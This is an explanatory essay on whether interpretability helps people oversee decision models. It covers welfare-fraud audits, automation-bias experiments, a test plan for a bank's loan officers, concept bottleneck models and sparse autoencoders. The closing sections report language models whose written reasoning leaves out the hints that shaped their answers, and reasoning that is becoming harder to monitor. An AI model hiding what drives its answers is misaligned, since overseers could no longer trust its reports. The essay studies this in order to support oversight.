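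The city's public account of the model is out of date. *Researchworthiness*, the Municipality of Amsterdam's entry in the Dutch government's register of algorithms, lists the model as out of use. Yet the entry, last changed in September 2025, still includes the claims that the model treats groups more equally than the existing process and selects cases better than staff do. The pilot contradicted both claims. An overseer who relied on the register would not learn why the city stopped using the model.

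### What interpretability contributed

The two audits are not a controlled comparison of a readable model and an unreadable one, because the cities scored different people for different purposes and Amsterdam tested its model far more thoroughly. Rotterdam had written code to check whether certain groups were overrepresented among people with high scores, but confirmed that it had not used the code.

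Readable variables were essential in Rotterdam. Without the variable names, the auditors couldn't have objected to the comments on appearance, built realistic test records or recognised language as a proxy for ethnic background. Whether the model itself was readable mattered less. The auditors found the main biases in Rotterdam by running decision trees that nobody can read. In Amsterdam, the main biases were found by comparing flags with outcomes, which would have worked equally well with a black box. Readable curves might have helped to explain the reversal, but no published account traces it to a particular curve.

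Sweden's Social Insurance Agency withheld its model and the model's variables from Lighthouse Reports, saying that disclosure would help fraudsters. Lighthouse Reports' *How we investigated Sweden’s Suspicion Machine* instead uses the outcomes of 6,129 investigations of parents who had claimed benefits for looking after a sick child. The agency had chosen 1,047 of them at random, and in that group women made no more mistakes than men. The model was still more than 1.5 times as likely to select women. This is stronger evidence of unfairness than anything in the Rotterdam audit, but it doesn't show which variables caused the disparity or what the agency should change.

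The form of the model matters more to the person selected. El Aazani and colleagues concluded that Rotterdam's boosted trees couldn't be meaningfully explained to citizens. The city could at best tell someone how many trees had selected her because of her age and how many because of her housing. With a simpler model, it could tell her it had selected her because she was in a certain age band and lived with housemates, and she could dispute either fact.

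### What auditors need access to

Lighthouse Reports spent nearly two years obtaining the Rotterdam material. The city released the model and code but refused to hand over the training data, sending charts of each variable instead. The file behind the charts accidentally included the individual records, without names. Rotterdam said this should not have happened and asked the journalists to delete the records. They kept them for the analysis, relying on an exemption for journalism in European data protection law. Without the records, they would have had no real cases to run through the model.

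In Amsterdam, the journalists designed the tests, and the city ran them on its own computers and returned totals for eight demographic characteristics, before and after reweighting. This protected applicants' privacy, but the journalists had to trust the city's figures. The city couldn't exactly reproduce some of its earlier results, though the conclusions stayed the same. Separate totals for women and for non-Dutch applicants also can't show how the model treated non-Dutch women, which was de Zwart's concern.

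Auditors also need outcomes for people the model did not flag, because otherwise they cannot tell whom it missed. El Aazani and colleagues therefore recommend that cities keep investigating a random sample. These checks burden people whom nobody suspects, so the sample should be small and the checks mild.

Rotterdam accepted the main findings. It said the model's purpose was to discover changes in people's circumstances quickly, before they built up debts, and agreed that the language variables were an unacceptable proxy for migrant background. The city had put the model on hold in mid-2021, and the Municipality of Rotterdam's register entry gives February 2022 as the end date, although some later accounts credit the 2023 investigation with ending its use. In October 2025 the Municipality of Rotterdam (2025) proposed changes to its rules for algorithms, citing a report by the city's Court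 of Audit and the AI Act.

There are still few independent evaluations of working public systems, according to *Applied and Filtered* (2026), which examines five years of real decisions at a public employment agency. The study follows people through the whole recruitment process, which can show whether the staff who act on a model's output reduce its errors or add to them.

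## Testing whether overseers catch errors

An audit can show that a model makes mistakes, but not whether a loan officer would notice one in a file she is reviewing. People who think control requires interpretability generally assume that she would notice more mistakes if she could see how the model works. Researchers can test this by giving people a model that is sometimes wrong and recording how they respond to its mistakes.

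Overseers can rely on a machine's output too much or too little. Automation bias is the tendency to accept the output without enough checking. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) divides it into errors of omission, where a person fails to act because the system raised no alarm, and errors of commission, where a person acts on a wrong recommendation despite evidence against it. In algorithm aversion, the opposite failure, people ignore a system that is more accurate than they are, often because they have seen it make a mistake.

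### Pricing apartments with a model

Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues tested the effect of showing people a model's weights in four experiments with 3,800 participants recruited online. They registered their hypotheses in advance so that they could not choose them to fit the results. Participants estimated the prices of apartments on New York's Upper West Side using a linear model. Everyone saw the same eight facts about each apartment, including the number of bedrooms, and the same predicted price.

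The experiment varied only how the model was presented. Some people saw a model that used two of the facts, bathrooms and floor area, and others saw one that used all eight. Within each group, half saw the weights and half saw only the prediction. The researchers chose ordinary apartments for which the two models gave the same prediction when rounded to the nearest $100,000.

The first experiment had 1,250 participants, including a group with no model. After practising on ten apartments, they worked through twelve more. For each one, those with a model guessed what it would predict, saw the prediction, and then estimated the sale price themselves. The last two apartments had more bathrooms than bedrooms, and the model priced them far too high. It added $350,000 per bathroom regardless of the number of bedrooms, so the two extra bathrooms in a one-bedroom, three-bathroom apartment added $700,000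 to its predicted price.

People who saw the weights of the two-variable model were the best at guessing its predictions, and they said they were slightly more confident in it. On the ordinary apartments, however, they followed it no more closely than people followed the eight-variable model with hidden weights. Both groups made larger errors than their model did, so they would have done better to copy it.

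For the apartment with three bathrooms, people who saw the model's weights stayed closer to its inflated price than people who saw only the prediction. For the apartment with two bathrooms, the two groups did not differ significantly in how close they stayed to the model's price, but those who saw the weights estimated the actual sale price less accurately. People who had no model did better on this apartment than people who had a model.

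The second experiment repeated the first with 750 new participants and prices divided by ten, in case New York's prices had confused people. The main results were the same. In both experiments, people who saw all eight weights were the worst at guessing the model's predictions, strayed furthest from its good predictions, and made the largest errors on ordinary apartments. The researchers looked for this pattern only after they had the data, so it is weaker evidence than the other results.

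### Judging first and getting a warning

In the third experiment, 1,000 people estimated all twelve prices before they heard about the model. They then saw each prediction next to their own estimate and could revise it. The researchers measured how far people moved towards the model:

weight of advice = |final estimate − first estimate| / |model's prediction − first estimate|

Someone who starts at $900,000, sees a prediction of $1.3 million and settles on $1.1 million has given the prediction a weight of 0.5. The average weight was about the same for the two-variable model with visible coefficients and the eight-variable model with hidden ones. Whether the advice was said to come from a "model" or a "human expert" also made no significant difference. But people who saw the coefficients were no longer worse at correcting the model on the unusual apartments.

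One possible reason is anchoring, the tendency to stay close to a number one has just seen. In the first two experiments, people gave their final estimate with their own guess of the model's prediction still on the screen. Those who knew the weights could guess the prediction well, so for an odd apartment the number they saw was much too high. Those who didn't know the weights guessed lower, apparently because they assumed the model would adjust for the strange layout. In the third experiment, people saw their own first estimate of the price instead. Another possible reason is information overload: the weights may have kept people from noticing what was strange about the apartment, and estimating the price first made them look at it.

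The fourth experiment, with 800 people, used only the two-variable model and dropped the guessing step. For the odd apartments, half the participants saw a red message saying that the combination of bedrooms and bathrooms was unusual and asking them to take it into account. Without the message, people again stayed closer to the inflated prices if they saw the weights. The message made people correct the model more, and among those who saw it, showing the weights no longer made a significant difference.

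Nobody in the fourth experiment made their own guess first, so anchoring on that guess can't be the whole explanation. But "overload" seems a strong word for a screen with two weights. The weights may have drawn people's attention to bathrooms and floor area and away from bedrooms, which the formula left out. Similarly, a neat table of points could lead Ana's officer to check the addition instead of the bank statement.

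These experiments don't show that a bank should hide its model's weights. The participants were members of the public who earned between $1 and $2.50, and they used one kind of model for one task. The experiments also measured how far people moved from the model's price, so someone who always guessed low would seem to have corrected an error. Software can show a warning like the red message for a one-bedroom apartment with three bathrooms because that combination is rare, but the same check would not catch Ana's missed payment, which is false but not unusual.

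### A faulty score in child welfare

Laboratory participants risk very little if they miss an error. De-Arteaga and her co-authors studied people with more at stake, the call workers in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, who decide whether a report of child abuse or neglect needs investigating. From August 2016, a tool showed them a score from 1 to 20 that reflected how likely the child was to be placed outside the home or to be the subject of another report. If the placement score was 18 or more, the software labelled the case a mandatory investigation, and a worker needed a supervisor's approval to drop it.

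The county later discovered that a fault had set some of the model's inputs to zero. It disclosed the fault, which few organisations do, and the researchers could recalculate the scores the workers should have seen. They compared these scores with the decisions on 11,802 reports.

The workers investigated 66% of all cases labelled mandatory, but only 57% of those where the label was wrong. Among cases with a displayed score between 11 and 15, they investigated almost 60% of those where the score was too low and about 30% of the others. The results of the investigations supported these choices, as more than half of the underestimated cases they investigated in this range led the agency to provide services, compared with 15% of the others. The workers were worse at correcting scores that were too high, except at the top of the scale.

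This is encouraging, but it doesn't show that the workers noticed anything wrong with the scores. They heard the calls and could open the county's records, which still had the correct information. A worker who judged each case mainly on this evidence would have produced the same pattern without suspecting the score. The researchers also define an erroneous score as one that differs from what the model would have given with correct inputs, but that score could be wrong about the child too.

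The tool showed no variables and gave no explanation. De-Arteaga and colleagues suggest that displaying the variables might have helped workers discover the fault. It might also have led them to trust the display and stop opening the records, and so miss more children at risk. We cannot tell from the study which is more likely.

In *How Do (Human) Child Welfare Workers Respond to Machine-Generated Risk Scores?*, Eiermann, Fitzpatrick and colleagues (2026) analysed transcripts of child welfare caseworkers' discussions and found that the caseworkers disregarded mid-range scores and paid attention to extreme ones. If this is typical, a fault that raises a family's score from 8 to 12 will do little harm, but one that raises it to 19 could do a lot.

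### Discriminatory advice

A model can also work as its developer intended and still give advice that an overseer should reject. The European Commission's Joint Research Centre studied this with 1,411 human resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany, as Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues describe in *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*. The professionals chose one applicant from each of 12 pairs, either to hire or to lend to. About a third decided alone. Another third had advice from a "generic" model that used gender and nationality, and the rest had advice from a "fair" model that did not.

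The advice came with an explanation that graded each variable, so users of the generic model might see two plus signs beside "male" and two minus signs beside "female". The researchers had also warned these users that relying on the model might lead them to discriminate, but they followed its advice as often as other users followed the fair model's.

Neither model had much influence. Even when one applicant's overall grade was two steps higher, the professionals chose that applicant only about 55% of the time. But this small influence was enough to change which applicants they discriminated against. Professionals who decided alone discriminated against men. Those who used the fair model did not, and those who used the generic model discriminated against women instead, as well as against Italian applicants.

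Gaudeul and colleagues interpret the results as algorithm aversion, because most participants would have earned more by following either model consistently. But the study is not a very direct test of oversight. Participants were paid according to how well a chosen applicant did at adding numbers or how much money the applicant returned in a game, not for preventing discrimination. In interviews afterwards, participants saw themselves as representing their employer and did not want to challenge its guidelines. They may have understood the plus and minus signs but had no reason to object, since an explanation does not give overseers the goal of preventing discrimination.

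People followed biased advice more readily in a University of Washington experiment than in the European study. According to HCAMag's *Human decisions in recruitment mirror AI bias*, participants picked three of five candidates to interview, with simulated AI advice that was neutral, moderately biased or severely biased. The four qualified candidates had equal credentials, so participants had little besides the advice to guide their choice. Applicants in the European study also differed in age, education, income and interview score, which may explain why the advice influenced decisions less.

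### Admissions officers who saw different scores

*Does Algorithmic Uncertainty Sway Human Experts?* (Lee, Alvero and colleagues, 2026) reports a field experiment at a selective American university. During the 2022 admissions cycle, officers reviewed 19,545 applications, each with a score from 1 to 10 for the applicant's chance of admission. Two models of similar accuracy had scored every applicant, and the researchers chose at random which score the officers saw. The models disagreed on 14,305 applicants, by an average of about two points.

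If the officers had relied heavily on the scores, the applicants who happened to get the higher of their two scores would have been admitted more often. Their admission rate was only 0.42 percentage points higher, which was not statistically significant. The researchers say their data rule out an effect of more than about one percentage point. Because the university admitted only about 4% of these applicants, an effect of one point would still have raised their chances by a quarter.

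The experiment measured whether scores changed decisions, not whether officers caught errors. An officer who never looked at the score would have passed this test. Lee and colleagues acknowledge that their result is consistent with officers either giving the score little weight or using it but ignoring small differences. The university had also presented the score as a rough guide to which files deserved attention, with no pass mark, whereas Ana's bank refuses everyone who scores below 20 unless an officer steps in.

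Experts who override a score don't necessarily improve on it. Lee and colleagues cite a study of bail in Kentucky, which found that judges overrode a default based on a risk score more often to impose harsher conditions on Black defendants than on comparable white ones. In Allegheny County, by contrast, following the tool alone would have produced a 20% gap between the shares of Black and white children investigated, and call workers' decisions reduced it to 9%.

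### Why overseers miss errors

Spillner, Ringe and colleagues (2025) found in *Can AI Explanations Make You Change Your Mind?* that many people barely look at explanations, which suggests that overseers can miss errors even when they aren't overloaded with information. Participants predicted which university students would drop out, first alone and then with advice from an AI system. The researchers hid an instruction in one of the explanations telling readers to choose the wrong answer, and 87% of those tested missed it. In 44.8% of cases, participants spent less than five seconds on the advice and explanation.

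The researchers now think they hid the instruction too well. Everyone who saw it had already picked the right answer, and the AI's advice matched it, so they had little reason to read further. Participants who decided within two seconds of seeing the advice were also right slightly more often than those who took over 20 seconds, perhaps because they had easier cases, so the study doesn't show that quick readers are bad overseers. It does show that a bank can't assume its officers have read an explanation just because it was on their screens.

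The third apartment experiment fits anchoring, but it changed both the number people saw and when they studied the apartment. The admissions experiment is evidence against strong anchoring, at least among experts with a thick file to read. In an earlier experiment cited by Spillner and colleagues, steps designed to make people think, such as having them decide before they saw the advice, reduced overreliance more than explanations did, though participants liked these steps less. Deciding first does little to catch errors that the person and the AI share. In Spillner's study, people spent about 46% less time on the advice when it agreed with their first choice, and they switched away from a choice the AI had agreed with in only 0.68% of cases. If Ana's officer and the model both rely on the same false booking, they will agree, and the officer will have little reason to look again.

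Some of the best evidence of automation bias among experts comes from radiology. The EDPS describes a 2023 study in which 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms with suggestions from an AI system. When the suggestions were wrong, the radiologists' accuracy fell significantly, whatever their level of experience, even though they had the scans in front of them. The term "automation bias" describes this behavior but doesn't explain it, and the cause could be anchoring, trust or haste. De-Arteaga and colleagues add that most studies of automation bias involve diagnosis, where people can in principle find out the truth, while most studies of algorithm aversion involve forecasts. Lending decisions rely on forecasts, so a bank should be prepared for loan officers who ignore the model as well as those who defer to it.

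Lack of time is a plausible cause, though the evidence for it is less direct. *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (Faas, Kerstan and colleagues, 2025) reports a study in which experts in psychology and computer science had 20 minutes to check an AI system's grading of 82 exam answers, or less than 15 seconds per answer. Many tried to check every answer and found this ineffective and frustrating. The researchers wanted to learn what overseers need and did not compare time limits. Participants asked for a clear account of their responsibilities, as did the European recruiters and lenders, who wanted guidance on when to override the system.

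The call workers dropped about a third of the cases labelled mandatory, even though they needed a supervisor's approval to do so. An approval rule doesn't necessarily stop people from overriding a model, but we don't know how many more cases they would have dropped without it.

The call workers probably succeeded largely because they had independent information, in records that the fault had not affected. But such information isn't enough to ensure that overseers catch errors. The people pricing apartments could see the number of bedrooms, and the radiologists could see the scans. None of these studies gave the information to some overseers and withheld it from others, so its effect remains uncertain.

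### Do people improve on the model?

Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024) combined the results of 106 experiments in *When Combinations of Humans and AI Are Useful*. On average, people working with AI did better than people alone but worse than the better of the two working alone. The losses were concentrated in decision-making tasks. Combinations tended to do better than either alone when the people were better than the AI, and worse than the AI alone when the AI was better. Explanations made no detectable difference on average.

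The apartment experiments show the same pattern, as does Spillner's study, whose participants were right 65.5% of the time alone and 72.3% with advice from an AI system that was right about 73% of the time. These averages show that a human does not necessarily add accuracy. They are less informative about oversight, because an overseer who corrects a few disastrous errors may be worth having even if she makes several small mistakes.

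In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), Ben Green examines 41 such policies and argues that people are mostly unable to do what the policies expect of them. He also argues that the policies make matters worse by giving agencies a reason to adopt faulty algorithms and someone to blame when the algorithms fail. He would require an agency to justify using an algorithm at all, show evidence that its form of oversight works, and submit both the justification and the evidence to public review.

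The call workers show that people can do the job, but they don't weaken Green's demand for evidence. They had good records, experience deciding without a score, and the power to disagree. An agency can't assume the same result without these conditions, and can still run a test if it has them.

### A test for Ana's bank

The bank first needs files for which it knows the right decision. It can plant errors in copies of old files, since repayment records don't cover refused applicants. For example, it could record a payment as missed when the attached bank statement shows that the applicant paid on time, so that the model gives 12 points instead of 22. Some errors should lead to wrong approvals, since an officer who only looks for unfair refusals would miss those. Most files should contain no error.

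The bank then assigns officers at random to three groups. One sees the file and the score, another also sees the explanation, and the third sees only the file. Comparing the first two groups shows what the explanation adds. Comparing them with the third shows whether the model leads officers into errors they would not have made alone, as it did with the oddly shaped apartments. Officers should have the same time per file as on a normal day. They may be more careful if they know which files are tests, so the bank should mix the copies into their usual work and tell them only that it sometimes does this. It should also make sure that no letter goes out for a test file.

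For each officer, the bank should calculate two rates:

- the catch rate, which is the share of wrong recommendations that she overrides;
- the mistaken override rate, which is the share of right recommendations that she overrides.

Suppose three officers each review 100 files, of which 20 contain a planted error that makes the recommendation wrong.

| | Ben | Carla | Dev |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total overrides | 20 | 20 | 4 |
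| Wrong recommendations overridden, out of 20 | 16 (80%) | 4 (20%) | 4 (20%) |
| Right recommendations overridden, out of 80 | 4 (5%) | 16 (20%) | 0 |
| Wrong decisions at the end | 8 | 32 | 16 |

Ben and Carla both have an override rate of 20%. Ben cuts the number of wrong decisions from 20 to 8, while Carla raises it to 32, about the result she would get by overriding files at random. Dev misses most of the errors, and his low override rate looks like automation bias, but he still does better than Carla. A manager who saw only the override totals would praise Carla and worry about Dev.

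The bank must also allow for errors being rarer in real life than in the test. If e is the share of recommendations that are wrong, c the catch rate and m the mistaken override rate, then

share of wrong decisions after review = e(1 − c) + (1 − e)m

Suppose only 2% of real recommendations are wrong. Out of 1,000 files, Ben would catch 16 of the 20 errors but wrongly override 49 of the 980 correct recommendations, leaving 53 wrong decisions instead of 20. To reduce the total, he would have to wrongly override fewer than about 1.6% of the correct recommendations. This comparison assumes that both kinds of mistake are equally bad and that Ben behaves the same when errors are rare. The bank should decide beforehand how many unnecessary overrides it would accept to correct one wrongful refusal.

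The same arithmetic applies to explanations. If officers with explanations catch 60% of the planted errors and wrongly override 10% of the right recommendations, they make 16 wrong decisions per 100 files. If officers without explanations catch 50% and wrongly override 5%, they make 14. In this case, the explanations would help officers find more errors but make their decisions worse overall.

With only 20 planted errors, Ben's true catch rate could plausibly be anywhere from 58% to 92%, so the bank should compare groups of officers before it judges individuals. It should also compare officers who joined before the bank introduced the model with those who joined later. *Heterogeneity in Algorithm-Assisted Decision-Making* (2022) makes this distinction among Allegheny County's call workers, because newer staff have never had to decide without a score.

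If officers miss too many errors, the bank can repeat the test and change one condition for half of them.

| Possible cause | What to change |
|---|---|
| Overload or distraction | Hide the weights until the officer asks for them |
| Anchoring | Have her record a decision before she sees the score |
| Lack of time | Double the minutes per file |
| Lack of authority | Let her override without a manager's approval |
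| No independent information | Attach the bank statement, if it was missing before |

Officers should also be able to mark a file as suspicious without overriding the score. If many mark the planted errors but let the decisions stand, they can see the problem, so a clearer explanation won't help. The bank needs to find out what stops them from acting.

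## Overseeing models that learn their own variables

Until now, people at Ana's bank have chosen the variables. Suppose the bank buys a language model, a large neural network trained to predict text, and uses it to recommend a decision based on Ana's letter, her bank statements and a photograph of her payslip. During training, this model forms its own internal variables without anyone telling it to count missed payments. These variables are long lists of numbers without names. The officer can see only the documents that go in and the recommendation that comes out.

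### Why pixels and word pieces explain so little

A language model receives text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, so "repayment" might be split into "rep" and "ayment". An image model receives the brightness of each pixel. The officer can check any of these inputs against the original, which she could not do with x₂. But the decision depends on meaning that no single token or pixel carries.

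Suppose Ana's letter includes the sentence "I did not miss the March payment." An attribution method might assign most of the refusal to "miss" and "payment". The officer would know where to look, but not whether the model had processed the sentence as a denial or an admission. X-rays have the same problem. A bone spur is a pattern across hundreds of pixels, any one of which could be just as bright in a healthy knee. A heat map can show that the model relied on the edge of the joint, but not whether it detected a spur there or a flaw in the image. *Interpretability Can Be Actionable* (Orgad, Barez and colleagues, 2026) makes this point about radiologists, who need to know whether a diagnosis depends on clinically relevant features and have little use for a list of active pixels.

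Tokens and pixels also represent different things in different cases. A missed payment takes 10 points off anyone's score, so an auditor can study how that variable affects 10,000 applicants. She would learn nothing from the average effect of the fortieth token, because it is "payment" in one letter and "the" in another.

Overseers therefore need information from between the raw inputs and the output, and that information must mean the same thing across cases. Developers can make the model predict named concepts as a step towards its output, search a trained model for patterns they can name, or have the model write out its reasoning.

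### Predicting named concepts first

A concept bottleneck model works in two steps. The first part, g, turns the raw input x into scores for a list of concepts that people have chosen. The second part, f, calculates the output from those scores:

x → ĉ = g(x) → ŷ = f(ĉ)

Because f receives only the concept scores, the x-ray can affect the result only through them. In *Concept Bottleneck Models* (2020), Koh, Nguyen and colleagues built such a model to grade knee arthritis. They had 36,369 data points in which radiologists had recorded the grade and ten findings, such as bone spurs and a narrowed joint space.

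An overseer corrects this model much as Ana's officer corrected the missed payment. A radiologist who notices that the model has mistaken a flaw in the image for a bone spur overwrites the bone spur score, and f recalculates the grade. When Koh and colleagues replaced two of the ten findings with the recorded values, the typical error fell from above 0.4 to about 0.3, on a scale from 0 to 3. Software, not a radiologist, made these corrections by copying them from the records, so the result assumes an overseer who is as accurate as the records and checks the most useful findings first.

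The concept models graded knees slightly better than an ordinary network, with an error of 0.418 against 0.441. On photographs of 200 bird species, the best concept model, which used 112 attributes such as wing colour, misidentified 19.9% of the birds, compared with 17.5% for the ordinary network. The knee task suits this approach unusually well because radiologists use the same findings to set the grade. A bank that had to list every concept relevant to repayment would probably leave some out.

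Concepts can also protect a model from shortcuts like the orange basketballs. Koh and colleagues pasted each bird species onto its own type of background for training and shuffled the backgrounds for the test. The ordinary network then misidentified 63% of the birds, and the concept models 48% to 50%. An attribute such as a black wing occurs in several species, and therefore against several backgrounds, so a model is less likely to learn the background in place of the attribute.

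Koh and colleagues compared three ways to train the parts. The developer can train them separately, with f learning from the true concept values. She can train g first and then train f on its scores. Or she can train both together by minimising

error in the output + λ × error in the concepts

With a small λ, training favors accurate output over accurate concepts. In the knee model with λ = 0.01, replacing the concept scores with the true findings made the grades slightly less accurate, so naming the concepts does not guarantee that correcting them will help. The f in the knee models was also a small neural network, so a radiologist could see the findings and test the effect of changing one, but she couldn't read the weight given to each. When the researchers tried a linear f instead, corrections helped less, and the researchers could not explain why.

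### Leakage

Corrections can fail because a concept score carries information beyond its stated meaning, which researchers call leakage. Suppose a model gives spurs a score of 0.95 in severely arthritic knees and 0.65 in mildly arthritic ones. Knees without spurs score below 0.5, so by the usual measure the model identifies every spur correctly. But f can use the size of the score to distinguish severe cases from mild ones. A radiologist who reads 0.65 as a 65% chance of a spur misunderstands it, and *Measuring Leakage in Concept-Based Methods* (2025) treats this loss of meaning as the central harm. If she confirms the spur and changes 0.65 to 1, she removes the information about severity, and the model grades a mild case as severe. *Towards Reasonable Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) warns that accurate corrections can worsen the output in this way.

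The hidden information can be unrelated to the concept. In an example from *If Concept Bottlenecks are the Question, are Foundation Models the Answer?* (2025), a model that predicts whether a person is male encodes the name of a basketball team in its score for "young". Similarly, a bank model's score for "steady income" could encode an applicant's district. The score would then be a proxy, but its name would give an auditor reading the list of concepts no reason to question it.

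*In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (2026) separates leakage between concepts, where one score carries information about another concept, from task leakage, which it defines as

I(Ĉᵢ; Y) > I(Cᵢ; Y)

Here I is the mutual information, which measures how much information one quantity contains about another. The score Ĉᵢ contains more information about the outcome Y than the true concept Cᵢ does.

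Leakage does not reduce accuracy, so an ordinary test will not detect it. *If Concept Bottlenecks are the Question* proposes a comparison an auditor could run. The auditor takes the concepts least related to the outcome and trains two simple classifiers to predict the outcome, one from the concepts' true values and one from the model's scores. If the second does much better, the scores contain information about the outcome that the true values do not. In the knee example, scores of 0.95 and 0.65 would perfectly separate severe cases from mild ones, even though the true value is "spur: yes" for both.

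A low leakage score can also mislead. *Measuring What Matters* (2026) measured leakage in four designs, and one scored almost zero because it predicts the outcome from the image, not from its concepts. The auditor should therefore also change some concept scores and check that the output changes.

One remedy, described in *There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025), is to pass f only a yes or a no for each concept. This removes the difference between 0.95 and 0.65, although *Measuring Leakage in Concept-Based Methods* finds that a weaker form of leakage remains. *In Defense of Information Leakage* objects that restricting a model to an incomplete list of concepts can make its predictions much worse. In that case, developers can add a separate, openly labelled path from the input to the output, but Koh and colleagues point out that this path may carry the same concept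 the overseer has just corrected. An open path still seems better for oversight than a leak, because its share of the output can be measured and shown to the officer.

### Language models with a concept layer

Designers of language models have only recently begun to build named concepts into them, according to *From Found to Designed* (2026). One design, CB-LLM, adds an unnamed path beside the concepts and trains that path to carry as little information about them as possible. The survey *Towards Intrinsic Interpretability of Large Language Models* (2026) explains that without this path, a fixed list of concepts would discard information the model needs.

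The company Guide Labs has tried this on a larger scale with Steerling-8B, a model with eight billion adjustable numbers that Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026) describe in *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*. Before a language model produces a token, it has condensed the text so far into a list of numbers, the hidden state h. It then multiplies h by a set of weights W for each possible token to give that token a score. Steerling divides h into three parts, so the score of a token y also has three parts:

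score(y) = k·W_y + u·W_y + ε·W_y

The part k comes from more than 33,000 named concepts, u comes from concepts that the model formed without names, and ε is the remainder. If the model writes "refused", a developer can list the named concepts that raised that word's score and how much each one added, as with the points in Ana's file.

The sum is exact because the remainder is defined as whatever the concepts leave over, so it would be exact even if the concepts explained nothing. The concepts' share of the total is a better measure, and Madsen and colleagues put it at 87.6%. That figure counts named and unnamed concepts together. A model in which named concepts contributed 80% and unnamed ones 8% would score the same as a model with the proportions reversed, but an officer could understand far less of the second model.

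The names are approximate as well. An AI judge gave them an average of 3.77 out of 5 for how well they matched the words their concepts promote. Madsen and colleagues give the example of a "sports" concept that also encodes gender. The calculation would correctly predict the effect of turning that concept down, but the name would describe only part of what the concept does. The division also covers only the final step. It doesn't show how the network got from Ana's letter to a high score for "late payment", and Madsen and colleagues don't claim that the whole model is understandable.

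Steerling improves on one weakness of attribution. Software measures a token's effect by removing it, but most language models were not trained on text with missing tokens, just as the loan model was not trained on some of the impossible records used for Shapley values. Steerling was trained to fill in hidden tokens, so text with a missing token resembles its training data.

On standard tests, Steerling came within about 10% of the average for open models of similar size trained with 2 to 16 times as much computing power. These are the developer's own results, and they suggest that a concept layer need not greatly reduce a language model's performance, though nobody has yet shown this for the largest models.

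### Sparse autoencoders

Most language models have no concept layer, so researchers look for concepts in the finished model. They can train a probe, a simple classifier that predicts one chosen concept from the hidden state. Madsen and colleagues stress that a successful probe shows that the information is present, but not whether the model uses it. Probes also cannot reveal concepts that researchers didn't think to test for.

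A sparse autoencoder searches without a list. It is a second, smaller network that researchers train on the hidden states of the first. Its encoder converts a hidden state h into a much longer list z, and its decoder tries to rebuild h from z:

z = ReLU(W_e h + b_e)

ĥ = W_d z + b_d

The W's and b's are numbers that training adjusts, and ReLU replaces negative values with zero. Training minimises

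‖h − ĥ‖² + λ Σ zᵢ

The first term is the error in rebuilding h. The second penalizes every active entry in z, so that only a few are active at a time. If λ is 0.1, an entry with a value of 2 adds 0.2 to the loss, so it lowers the total loss only if it reduces the rebuilding error by more than 0.2. Developers also fix the length of each column of W_d, because training could otherwise reduce the penalty by shrinking z and enlarging W_d to match.

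Researchers call the entries of z features. They hope each feature will stand for one recognisable thing, whereas a single number in h usually helps represent many. The loss has no term for meaning, so people or, more often, other language models label the features after training. They read the passages on which a feature is most active and describe what those passages have in common. If feature 4,127 is most active on "overdue", "in arrears" and "missed the deadline", the label might be "late payment".

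To test the label, researchers give a language model only the label and some new passages, ask it to predict where the feature will be active, and compare its predictions with the real values. Some passages should activate the feature only weakly or not at all, because a label based on the strongest examples may be too narrow. For example, feature 4,127 might also respond to "the late Mr Smith".

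A second test is to change the feature and check whether the output changes as the label implies. Templeton and colleagues at Anthropic did this in *Scaling Monosemanticity* (2024) with a feature for the Golden Gate Bridge. When they fixed it at ten times its normal maximum, the model began to claim that it was the bridge. This is good evidence that the feature can affect the output in the expected direction, but weaker evidence about ordinary answers, in which the feature never reaches such values.

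Later results are mixed. Orgad and colleagues list methods that use sparse autoencoders to edit models or remove unwanted knowledge from them. They also cite the AxBench benchmark, in which better prompts or a little more training often steered models more successfully than interpretability methods did. Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind reported in 2025 that ordinary probes recognised unfamiliar kinds of harmful requests better than probes built on sparse autoencoder features, and their team gave research on sparse autoencoders a lower priority. According to Madsen and colleagues, Korznikov and colleagues (2026) found that autoencoders with partly random components matched fully trained ones on some common tests. Guide Labs offers a competing approach and stands to benefit from these criticisms, but other groups ran the experiments.

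Autoencoders that start from different random numbers also produce different sets of features. An auditor checking whether the bank's model responds to applicants' ethnic background might find a feature for it in one run and not in the next. If she finds one, she can investigate it, but the model may still respond to ethnic background even if she doesn't.

### Written reasoning

Many language models write out intermediate steps, called a chain of thought, before they answer. For Ana, the text might read: "The applicant missed a payment in March. Her debts take up 30% of her income. I recommend refusal." The officer can read this without special software and can check the first sentence against the bank statement.

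The text a model writes while working on a problem can affect its decision, unlike a letter written afterward, because each new token depends on the tokens before it, including the model's own. On a long problem, the model may have to write down a result to use it later. The text can therefore reveal a misread document or an unsuitable plan while there is still time to act.

A model's written reasoning can also leave out what influenced its answer. Madsen and colleagues point out that standard training does not force the text to match the calculation. In *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2023), Turpin and colleagues showed models multiple-choice examples in which the right answer was always A. The models then tended to choose A for new questions, and wrote plausible arguments for it that did not mention the pattern. In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*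 (2025), Chen and colleagues at Anthropic added hints to questions. When the hint changed the answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in 25% of cases and DeepSeek's R1 in 39%. Both models are old, so the percentages may no longer be typical, but the method is still useful. A bank could add an irrelevant detail, such as a foreign-sounding name, to copies of old files and check whether the model's recommendation changes without its reasoning mentioning the detail.

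Researchers can also cut the reasoning short or insert a mistake and let the model continue. If the answer stays the same whatever the text contains, the text probably didn't produce it. This tests the model over many cases. In a single case, the answer may stay the same because Ana's debts would have been enough for a refusal anyway.

A model can put into words only some of the internal states that affect its answers. Gurnee and colleagues examined these "verbalizable" representations in July 2026. Overseers most need to know about the states that influence a recommendation but never appear in the model's text. That text may also become less useful as models improve. In September 2026, OpenAI reported that the reasoning of GPT-6 Astra, its flagship model, was harder to monitor.

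### How developers oversee software agents

Software developers already supervise models that write down their reasoning. A software agent is a language model that plans a task, edits files and runs programs with little supervision. In *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026) interviewed 17 developers who used agents at least weekly and asked what they did before, during and after a task.

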